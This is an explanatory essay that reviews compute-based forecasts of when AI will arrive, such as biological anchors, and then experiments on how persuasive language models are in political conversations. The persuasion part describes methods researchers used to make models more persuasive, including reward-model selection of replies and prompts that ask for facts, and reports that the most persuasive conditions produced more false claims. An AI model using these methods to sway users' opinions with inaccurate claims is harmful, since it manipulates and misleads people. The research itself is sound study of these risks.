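In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated from the retina that matching the brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second. When he wrote the paper in 1997, the largest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of that speed. He expected them to pass it within a decade, but he doubted that anyone would use such an expensive machine to do what any person can do. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

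Moravec had made earlier forecasts by the same method. In the early 1970s his threshold was 10¹² operations per second, and he suggested in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) that machines might match people "perhaps by the next decade". By the mid-1980s he had raised the threshold to 10¹³ and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by about 2020 or 2030. He explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he later raised it to 10¹⁴ because he began scaling up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. His forecast date hardly changed, because computing costs were falling faster than he had expected.

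Moravec also argues in his paper that AI improves as fast as researchers' computers do. General computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers' budgets shrank and their machines stayed at about a million instructions per second. He blames this for the field's slow progress. Once researchers had faster machines, their programs began to read printed text and recognise speech.

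Moravec found further support in Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialized chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, so the match can't confirm the estimate.

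In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Bostrom (1998) put the brain's computing capacity between 10¹⁴ operations per second, which was Moravec's estimate, and 10¹⁷, enough to simulate each neuron individually. The fastest computer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the low end between 2004 and 2008 and the high end between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom also guessed that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them by about 2012. In a 2008 postscript, he put the probability of superhuman AI by 2033 at less than 50 per cent.

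The inventor Kurzweil (2005) gave the most detailed timetable in *The Singularity Is Near*. He predicted that supercomputers would have enough hardware to emulate human intelligence by 2010, and that machines the size of a personal computer would have enough by 2020. He expected software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He also predicted that computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which, by the end of the 2020s. Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil*, a list of his forecasts, includes the prediction that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2020.

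Kurzweil thought software was needed as well as hardware, and he expected it to come from studying the brain, because scanners and brain models were improving exponentially. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) points out that he shows brain research is moving fast but never uses that speed to estimate how many years the work will take, so he gives no reason to think the software will be ready when the hardware is.

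### When the hardware arrived

| Threshold (operations per second) | Forecast | When computers reached it | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴, best supercomputer | Bostrom: 2004–2008 | 2005, Blue Gene/L | no breakthrough in general AI |
| 10¹⁶, best supercomputer | Kurzweil: by 2010 | 2011, K computer | a program won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* |
| 10¹⁷, best supercomputer | Bostrom: 2015–2024 | 2018, Summit | programs beat the best Go players |
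| 10¹³ for $10,000 | Moravec in the 1980s: 2020–2030 | by 2020, with ten times the speed | GPT-3 wrote fluent but unreliable text |
| 10¹⁴ for $1,000 | Moravec in 1998: 2020s | by the mid-2020s, on 16-bit numbers | chatbots answered questions and wrote code |
| 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | Kurzweil: 2020 | not yet | — |

The hardware forecasts were good, especially those for supercomputers. Bostrom's dates were right at both ends of his range. Kurzweil's first date was about a year early, but his forecast for 2020 was far too high. An NVIDIA V100 cost about $10,000 that year and performed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so $1,000 bought about 10¹³ FLOP/s, a thousandth of what he had predicted. Gaming cards provided more FLOP/s per dollar, but not nearly enough to close the gap. The blog post *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) finds that an expensive desktop computer fell short of an older version of his forecast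 by a similar factor.

The claims about ability did much worse. In an October 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's estimate for the brain, 10¹⁴ operations per second, but that general AI seemed to have had no dramatic breakthrough in recent years. That much computing power was therefore not sufficient for general AI.

Moravec could reply that AI researchers didn't have Blue Gene/L. In 1997 the US government ordered a computer with 3 × 10¹² operations per second for $94 million, and at that rate 10¹⁴ would have cost about $3 billion. In 2004 Virginia Tech built a machine with 10¹³ for about $6 million, or $60 million for 10¹⁴. By 2020 the price of 10¹⁴ had fallen to $10,000, partly because the 2020 figure counts 16-bit operations, which are easier. AI improved a great deal over those years. This fits Moravec's claim that AI depends on the hardware researchers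 can get, but it doesn't show that anything special happens at 10¹⁴.

Moravec's cheap machine also has less memory than he estimated it would need. He thought a brain's worth of computing required 100 million megabytes, one byte for each operation per second, because computers had always kept roughly that ratio. They no longer do. An NVIDIA Rubin chip performs 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 40 times the speed he thought necessary, but holds only 288 gigabytes, so it would take almost 350 chips to supply the memory.

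Today's language models can converse fluently with much less computing power than any of the three forecasters estimated for the brain. Llama 3 70B uses about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and people speak at three or four tokens per second, so the model can talk at human speed on about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s.

Training the same model took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take a machine at Moravec's threshold 2,000 years. Moravec foresaw that large computers would train programs and that manufacturers would copy the results into many smaller machines, but his threshold applies only to the smaller machines. A forecast that includes training needs an estimate of total operations as well as operations per second.

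### From a brain to a training run

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast around that total in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She associated such AI with a rise in world economic growth from about 3 to 30 per cent per year. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the model treats compute as the main bottleneck.

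Her main method starts from a brain speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. She allows the AI model ten times that, partly because engineers' designs may be less efficient than evolved ones. A transformative model would then use about 10¹⁶ FLOP to do the work a person does in one second (a "subjective second").

Cotra then converts 10¹⁶ FLOP per second into a number of parameters. Neural networks use 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. She expects a model working at human speed to process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second, because synapses receive spikes at roughly that rate, people speak about 2.5 words per second, and human reactions take 0.1 to 0.25 seconds. From the resulting range, she picks about 30 FLOP per parameter per second. Dividing 10¹⁶ by 30 gives roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than her estimate of the number of synapses in the brain.

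Larger models need more training data. Her formula for the total is:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples, with K and α estimated from existing models. H is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds the model must work before it gets feedback on how well it did. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while one learning to master new skills over several months may get no feedback on its approach until the end.

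Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty. Assume one training example per parameter, a simplification she uses in a rough calculation about mice. Horizons of one second and one year then give:

- 10¹⁶ × 1 × 3 × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP
- 10¹⁶ × 3 × 10⁷ × 3 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10³⁸ FLOP

This is close to the range of her own median estimates, 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. Both calculations use the same brain speed and size, so the factor of about 30 million between the results comes entirely from the horizon.

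The last step is to estimate the year when a training budget could first buy the FLOP required. The FLOP that a budget can buy rises as chips get cheaper and companies spend more, while better algorithms reduce the FLOP required. Each input is a probability distribution, so the forecast is too, and it was centred around 2050.

### A lifetime or the whole of evolution

The model also includes estimates that take the total computation for training directly from biology, without using the size of the network. One of these assumes that AI will learn about as efficiently as a growing person. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years (10⁹ seconds). Cotra multiplies this by 1,000, partly because AI models need far more data than people do. GPT-3, for example, trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 periods of 32 years.

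Another estimate assumes that developers must repeat all the work of natural selection. Cotra guesses that our ancestors since the first neurons were mostly tiny creatures like nematode worms, with about 10²¹ alive at a time, each performing 10⁴ FLOP/s. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, or several hundred million years, their nervous systems would have performed 10⁴¹ FLOP in total.

The table shows how long a hypothetical data centre with 100,000 Rubin chips would take to perform each total number of operations at its peak speed of 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

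| Anchor | Training FLOP | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 42 minutes |
| Human lifetime × 1,000 | 10²⁷ | 29 days |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 800 years |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 8 billion years |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 8 trillion years |

Evolution requires 10¹⁷ times as much computation as a lifetime. If the price of a FLOP halved every two years and budgets stayed the same, this difference would delay the forecast date by 113 years. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold per year, as they have recently, the delay would be 24 years, but budgets would outgrow the world economy long before then.

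The lifetime figure alone turned out to be too low. Llama 3 70B used six times that amount in 2024 without transforming the economy.

Cotra gives the lifetime estimate a weight of 5 per cent. The short-horizon network gets 20 per cent, and the medium- and long-horizon networks together get about 45 per cent. Another 10 per cent goes to a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, because, she reasons, evolution searched through genomes rather than whole brains. The evolution estimate gets about 10 per cent, which leaves 10 per cent for the chance that even 10⁴¹ FLOP would be too little.

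These weights are personal judgements, and some of the evidence behind them is unrelated to brains. Cotra rules out totals below 10²³ FLOP, the amount used for DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, and reduces the probability of totals up to 10²⁷. She reasons that if so little computation were enough, some company would probably have already built transformative AI and made a very large profit. These adjustments remove about 30 per cent of the lifetime estimate's probability.

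### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2021 that brains and AI systems use computation too differently for anyone to forecast AI's arrival from the brain's computation. His analogy was that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody could have forecast AI by asking when engineers could supply a computer with that much power. Evolution, a child and a training algorithm search for good solutions in different ways, so the computation one needs doesn't determine what another will need. The amount AI needs depends on methods that researchers may not have invented yet.

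According to *Bio Anchors*, a summary of the debate, he thought the computation needed for training lay somewhere between that of evolution and that of a human childhood, and he expected new methods to bring it closer to the childhood figure. The two figures differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, which is too wide a range to give a date, but his view suggests that Cotra's forecast was more likely to be too late than too early.

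Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended a more modest use of the model. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), published shortly before Yudkowsky's objection, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. He repeated this in his reply to Yudkowsky. Cotra estimates how much computation would be enough with methods like those of 2020. Better methods would need less computation and bring AI sooner, so her estimate works as a rough upper limit.

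Treating the estimate as an upper limit is a good answer to people who think transformative AI is centuries away, because they have to explain why even an enormous training run would fail. But using it this way means accepting Yudkowsky's main point, since an upper limit is compatible with any earlier date.

The upper limit is also uncertain. Cotra gives an 80 per cent probability that the long-horizon estimate or a smaller one would be enough, but she can see how someone might say one in three. An upper limit on the computation needed also limits the arrival date only if somebody can afford that much computation. She describes the evolution total as almost twenty powers of ten beyond what anyone could reasonably afford in 2020, so even if 10⁴¹ FLOP were certain to be enough, we couldn't conclude that AI would arrive this century.

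### The right date for the wrong reason

Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2026. He credits it with recognising that scaling up neural networks would work and with predicting the AI boom, but he no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible. He reports that most people in the current debate expect human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, except those who think today's methods will lead nowhere. These newer forecasts could also be wrong, since nobody has built human-level AI yet.

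One likely reason for the late date is that the model assumes slow algorithmic progress. For the lifetime estimate, it assumes that the compute required halves every 3.5 years and falls at most a hundredfold in total, which would take 23 years. Ho and colleagues later estimated that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error halves every eight months. At that rate, a hundredfold reduction takes about four and a half years. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to an earlier date, about 2040.

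Her forecast may therefore have been right about the mechanism and wrong about the date. Kurzweil may still be right about the date, since he kept to 2029 for human-level AI in *The Singularity is Nearer*, and that is three years away. Whether computers pass his Turing test by then will depend partly on the rules, because it is much easier to fool a casual judge for five minutes than an expert for two hours. But he may be wrong about the mechanism, because today's language models learned mostly from text, and their developers didn't obtain the software by scanning brains as he expected. Hardware also didn't become as cheap by 2020 as he forecast.

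Even a correct date would be weak evidence for his method, because he has made many dated forecasts and some were bound to come true. In 2009, for example, he claimed that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025).

Bostrom was right about the hardware and cautious about the date of superhuman AI, but he expected researchers to copy the brain's learning rules. He wrote that backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, worked for networks of a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. Developers now use it to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Moravec predicted the training method more accurately. He expected programs to learn most of their content from examples on large central computers, which is how companies now build language models. That part of his forecast doesn't depend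 on how many operations a brain performs.

### What forecasters measure now

Many forecasters now extrapolate from what AI systems can do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If time horizons started at eight hours and doubled every four months, they would reach a working month of 167 hours after 4.4 doublings, or about 18 months.

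Alexander credits Cotra's report with introducing the idea of time horizons, but Cotra's effective horizon differs from METR's time horizon. Cotra's is how long a model must work during training before it gets feedback, while METR's is the length of task that a trained model can complete. A model could learn from feedback every few seconds during training and still complete tasks that take hours.

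Other forecasters combine many benchmark scores into one index and extend its trend. An index covers more abilities than a single test, but it can rise because developers have trained for the tests, and it doesn't show what score would count as human-level. Others estimate how much AI systems speed up AI research. Faster research could make any trend fitted to past data unreliable, but writing code faster may not help much if researchers are waiting for chips to run their experiments.

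A forecaster who uses any of these methods still has to assume that a trend will continue. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and checkable results, which much real work lacks. But anyone who forecasts the length of tasks that models will be able to do next year can check the forecast then by giving models tasks of that length. When Blue Gene/L passed a brain threshold in 2005, its owners couldn't infer from that what it could do.

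## Does more computation make a model more persuasive?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on training compute and persuasion. Models trained with more compute were more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in compute added only about 1.6 percentage points to their persuasive effect. Changing how a model of the same size was trained or instructed often added more.

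### Nine minutes with a chatbot

The team ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged written messages with a language model, and then rated the statement again. The researchers instructed the model to persuade each participant to adopt one of 707 stances, which they had balanced between left and right. Participants had to complete at least two turns and could continue for up to ten. They averaged seven turns, or nine minutes.

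A control group answered the same questions without a persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in points on the 0–100 scale, reported as percentage points (pp). Because it is an average, an effect of 10 pp could mean that everyone moved ten points, or that one person in five moved fifty and the rest didn't move.

The researchers measured a model's scale by the total FLOP used to pre-train it. Their 17 basic models ranged from 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, for a model with half a billion parameters, to an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok-3. But companies also post-train their models in different and mostly secret ways, so comparing GPT-4.5 with Grok-3 doesn't isolate the effect of scale. The team therefore gave a set of open models, whose parameters anyone can download, the same training on 100,000 examples of ordinary conversation,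 so that differences among them would come mainly from pre-training.

| Models | Gain per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 1.59 pp | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with identical post-training | 1.83 pp | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models post-trained by their developers | 0.32 pp | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The gain is the slope of a straight line fitted to the persuasive effect against the logarithm of compute. A more flexible curve didn't predict the results significantly better. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of the leading models of the time at 10.6 pp, so the line predicts 12.2 pp for a model with ten times their compute and 13.8 pp for one with a hundred times.

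The models that companies had post-trained themselves didn't follow the line closely. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 pp. GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5 pp with an estimated five and a half times as much compute, and Grok-3 moved them by 9.1 pp with an estimated twelve times as much. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o, presumably the same size as the later one, moved them by 8.6 pp. In a direct test between the two versions, the newer one was ahead by 3.5 pp.

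### Training a model to persuade

The two versions of GPT-4o show that post-training can matter a great deal, but only OpenAI knows what it changed. To see what deliberate training for persuasion could do, the researchers built a reward model, which is a model that scores another model's output. It worked in three steps:

1. The team collected 56,283 persuasive conversations, each with a record of the participant's opinion at the end.
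2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to a given point and predict how persuasive it would turn out to be.
3. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. The reward model scored them all, and the software sent only the best one.

The gain comes from choosing among the arguments the persuading model already produces. Its parameters stay the same, so it doesn't learn to write better ones. The gain is larger when the arguments vary more in persuasiveness. If persuasiveness followed a normal distribution and the reward model could predict it perfectly, the best of 12 replies would be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average reply. With 20 candidates, the number used in the third experiment, it would be about 1.9.

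Using a reward model to choose among replies worked much better on some models than on others. It added 2.32 percentage points to the average persuasive effect of the open models, which was 7.3 points without it, but only 0.63 points to that of the companies' own models, which started at 9.8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the companies' post-training makes replies more uniform, so the reward model has less variety to choose from.

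With the reward model's help, the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, rose from about 6 to about 9 percentage points, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. But their reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, and it assessed a dozen candidates for every reply the small model sent. The full system was therefore much larger than the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the messages. Showing that a laptop is enough would require repeating the experiment with a small reward model.

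The team also tried a simpler method, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. They trained the open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added just 0.26 pp, which could easily be due to chance. One possible reason is that many of the participants in these conversations were easy to persuade, so the models may have learned to copy unremarkable arguments. The reward model has less of this problem because it compares several replies to the same person.

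### Prompts and personal details

Instructions can change how persuasive a model is without further training. In each conversation, the model received one of eight prompts at random. The most basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as it could. Others were to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's views at length before arguing, a technique known as deep canvassing.

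The most successful prompt told the model to present a lot of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by only a little over half as much, and the prompts for moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic one. Hackenburg and colleagues note that these techniques may still work well for human persuaders, since people may find an AI less convincing when it tries to be empathetic.

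Tailoring arguments to the individual increased persuasion by only 0.43 percentage points on average across the methods the researchers tried. They gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also details such as age, education and party.

### How much compute is a better method worth?

The slope allows us to express each of these gains as an amount of training compute. Dividing the gain by 1.59 pp gives the number of tenfold increases that would have the same effect. For the newer version of GPT-4o:

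3.50 ÷ 1.59 = 2.2 tenfold increases, and 10^2.2 ≈ 160

OpenAI would have needed about 160 times as much pre-training compute to get the same improvement from scale alone.

| Change | Gain | Tenfold increases | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 pp | 2.2 | × 160 |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 pp | 1.5 | × 29 |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence | 2.29 pp | 1.4 | × 28 |
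| Reward model, companies' models | 0.63 pp | 0.4 | × 2.5 |
| Personal details | 0.43 pp | 0.3 | × 1.9 |

The last column is very sensitive to the slope. The GPT-4o improvement would be equivalent to multiplying compute by anywhere from 44 to about 1,900 across the slope's 95 per cent interval. For the open models, the slope of 1.83 is more suitable, and it lowers the reward model's compute equivalent from 29 times to about 19 times.

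The estimate is rough, but its order of magnitude is still informative. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold per year, 2.2 tenfold increases in computation would take a little over three years. OpenAI made the same improvement in less than eight months, apparently without a larger model and, as far as outsiders know, without trying to make it more persuasive.

### More persuasive and less accurate

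The researchers also checked whether the models' claims were true. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and a version of it with web search to rate the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). Overall, 81 per cent of the claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for accuracy.

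Among the open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. The other ways of increasing persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer version of GPT-4o than for the older one. With the prompt asking for facts and evidence, 62 per cent of the newer version's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other prompts. The reward model reduced the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

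The researchers then used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations it predicted would be the most persuasive, based on the AI model, training, prompt and personal details used in each. These moved opinions by 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. The AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with 5.6 in the average condition, and 30 per cent of them were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent. That is about seven inaccurate claims per conversation, up from about one.

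The false claims weren't necessarily what persuaded people. In one test, the team told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. But this instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test could hardly have detected an effect. A comparison across all the conditions gives better evidence. Conditions with more false claims weren't more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The false claims may appear because a model asked for more facts runs out of true ones that support its case.

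### One message or a conversation?

An earlier experiment seemed to show that increasing models' size would soon stop making them more persuasive. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg and a partly different team had 24 models write messages of about 200 words on ten US political issues. In April and May 2024, 25,982 Americans took part, and those in the AI group each read one message and couldn't reply. The two leading models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

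The study's preprint had a different title, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024). A logarithmic law and diminishing returns describe the same curve. If every tenfold increase in parameters adds the same number of points, each additional parameter adds less than the one before. The conversation experiments also produced a curve of this shape, so the two studies agree more than their titles suggest.

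The two studies' slopes are also closer than they look. The single-message study reports a gain of 1.26 percentage points (pp) for each unit of the natural logarithm of a model's parameter count, or 2.9 pp for a tenfold increase in parameters. That is also the gain per tenfold increase in compute if the amount of training text stays the same, because compute then grows in proportion to the parameters. If the text grows in proportion to the parameters, ten times the parameters take a hundred times the compute, and the gain per tenfold increase in compute is 1.45 pp. The figure for conversations, 1.59 pp, lies between the two. The studies used different countries, issues and models, but these numbers are not evidence that scale matters more in a conversation than in a single message.

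The single-message study gives a reason to expect the gains to stop. The researchers scored each message on whether it was readable, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. Larger models scored higher, while very small ones often wrote nonsense. Once the researchers adjusted for the score, the link between size and persuasion was no longer statistically significant. The leading models already had perfect scores, so a larger model couldn't score higher. This explanation is tentative because the researchers couldn't assign the scores at random, so some other property of larger models may be responsible.

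More computation could improve persuasiveness further in a conversation than in a single message, because the model has to write a good reply many times in a row. Suppose 95 per cent of one model's replies are sensible and relevant, and 99 per cent of another's. The difference is four percentage points for a single message, but over seven turns the first model avoids mistakes in 70 per cent of conversations and the second in 93 per cent. A conversation also lets the model answer a particular objection, which takes knowledge that a prepared message may not need.

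In the *Science* experiments, GPT-4o moved opinions by about 3 percentage points more in a conversation than with a single 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 by about 3.6 points more. The larger model gained slightly more from conversation, as this argument predicts, but the two comparisons come from different experiments and the difference between them is small.

### Do newer models persuade more?

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments in August and November 2025. The models argued about the US minimum wage and about whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower in-state college tuition. The researchers measured the share of people who ended up on the model's side, so their percentages can't be compared with points on the 0–100 scale.

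All four models in the first experiment were more persuasive than a video of 30 to 60 seconds by a human advocate. On immigration, the models won over 20.3 per cent of people on average, compared with 13.5 per cent for the video. An earlier study with an older Claude model had found no significant difference between AI and campaign advertisements. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models much more persuasive.

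Their two experiments also allow a more direct check, because both included Grok 4, while the other three companies released new models between the first experiment and the second. The table shows how far each company's model was ahead of Grok 4.

| Company's models | Minimum wage, August → November | Immigration, August → November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.2 → 6.0 pp | 3.6 → 7.3 pp |
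| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash → Gemini 3 | 1.4 → 2.9 pp | 2.1 → 3.2 pp |
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1 → GPT-5 | −1.0 → 3.8 pp | 0.2 → 3.8 pp |

The lead grew in all six cases, which suggests that the newer models were more persuasive. But the evidence is weak, because most of the individual changes are within the margin of error and all six depend on the same Grok 4 results. In November the models also argued against whatever view the participant already held, whereas in August they always took the same side.

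In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive. In their first two studies, AI moved opinions by an average of 13.9 percentage points, compared with 10.6 for the leading models of early 2025. But every model in these studies was prompted to give facts and evidence, and the studies covered only ten issues, so newer models are only one possible reason for the higher figure.

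General test scores seem to be a poor guide to which of the leading models is most persuasive. xAI had reported that Grok 4 scored 50.7 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects. That was about twice what OpenAI's o3 had scored a few months earlier, but Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four models in November. The ranking also depends on the prompt. With a plain instruction to persuade, GPT-5 came first, at 20.4 per cent. With the prompt asking for facts and evidence, which had worked best in the *Science* experiments, GPT-5 fell to 11.0 per cent and came last, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 both improved.

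*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) gives another example of a model that scored poorly on a test but persuaded people well. OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance at persuading a perfectly rational bot when it had to plan around the bot's beliefs and desires without being told what they were. Human persuaders could do this. But when both tried to persuade real people, o3 succeeded 66 per cent of the time and the human persuaders 45 per cent.

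By contrast, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI on nine controversial topics, which found a strong positive correlation between a model's general capability and its success at changing people's minds. Both results can be true, because capability will predict persuasion well if a comparison includes weak models that can barely hold a conversation. Among four leading models that all argue fluently, post-training and prompts can easily determine which are more persuasive.

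### The case that scale matters more

How scale compares with post-training depends on the starting point. Among open models with identical post-training, compute rises about 5,000-fold from the smallest to the largest, or 3.7 tenfold increases. At 1.83 percentage points per tenfold increase, that adds 6.8 points, almost twice the gain from the best change in post-training. Scale looks minor only to a company that already has a leading model and finds the next tenfold increase very expensive.

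The flat slope among the companies' own models is weak evidence that scale has stopped helping them. Its interval runs from −1.18 to 1.85 pp, which just includes the slope for the open models. There were only a few of the companies' own models, and their compute figures are outside estimates. The GPT-4.5 estimate, for example, rests on remarks by industry insiders that the model used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. Errors in such estimates tend to make a slope look flatter than it is. If the companies with the largest models post-trained them in ways that made them less persuasive, that would also hide some of the benefit of scale.

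Larger models may also make better use of good methods. The prompt asking for facts and evidence helped GPT-4.5 more than it helped the older GPT-4o. Training and running a reward model also takes compute, which the pre-training total doesn't include. Hackenburg and colleagues say the effect of scale could increase again with new kinds of models.

### The case for a ceiling set by the audience

Someone who already agrees at 90 out of 100 can move up by only ten points, however good the persuader. The most persuasive conditions in the *Science* experiments had an effect of about 26 percentage points among people who initially disagreed, compared with 15.9 among all participants. Some psychologists also argue that people are hard to persuade by nature, because they judge what they hear by what they already believe and how much they trust the source.

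Persuasion may be limited more by how little attention people will give a chatbot than by how firmly they hold their views. The participants were paid to take part, and few voters would choose to spend nine minutes debating pension policy with a chatbot. The effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the people who had talked to the newer models in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, it had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points.

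None of the experiments has found the limit of how far an audience can be persuaded. In conversations, a straight line fitted the effect of compute just as well as a curve that levels off. But the line is so shallow that scaling alone is unlikely to reveal the limit. Doubling the leading models' persuasive effect of 10.6 percentage points would take 6.7 tenfold increases in compute, or nearly five million times as much. A better post-training method could reach the limit much sooner.

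## Does AI persuade better because it writes faster?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in experiments with nearly 7,000 people, AI systems moved opinions further than professional canvassers and champion debaters did. When the researchers made the AI write messages as short and as slow as the debaters', its lead over the best debaters disappeared. They conclude that AI's advantage probably comes from its writing rate.

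This is the best evidence so far that any kind of rate contributes to persuasive power. But the rate is in words per second, not operations per second, and much of its effect may come from the length of the AI's messages. In that case, speed matters only because people take too long to type messages of that length.

### Four experiments and five groups of people

The researchers ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. Software randomly matched each participant with a human or AI persuader without revealing which. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic. Comparing the persuaders' results with this group's removes any change that comes just from chatting and answering the same questions twice.

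The first three experiments covered ten British policy proposals, such as raising the state pension age or allowing more immigrants. Participants rated their agreement before and after a text conversation, as in the *Science* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The conversations here typically had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and all of them received the prompt asking for facts and evidence.

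| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | none | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | about 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

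The last figure comes from the second experiment alone, while the other leads come from pooled data from the first three. In the first experiment, AI led the debaters by 6.0 points, so coaching narrowed the gap by about two points on a like-for-like basis.

The researchers tried hard to find and motivate good human persuaders. The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 ordinary people in a three-week contest of 9,475 conversations. Each debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which ten proposals everyone would argue for, so they could choose ones that suited them. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best persuader in every group except the ordinary people won £1,000.

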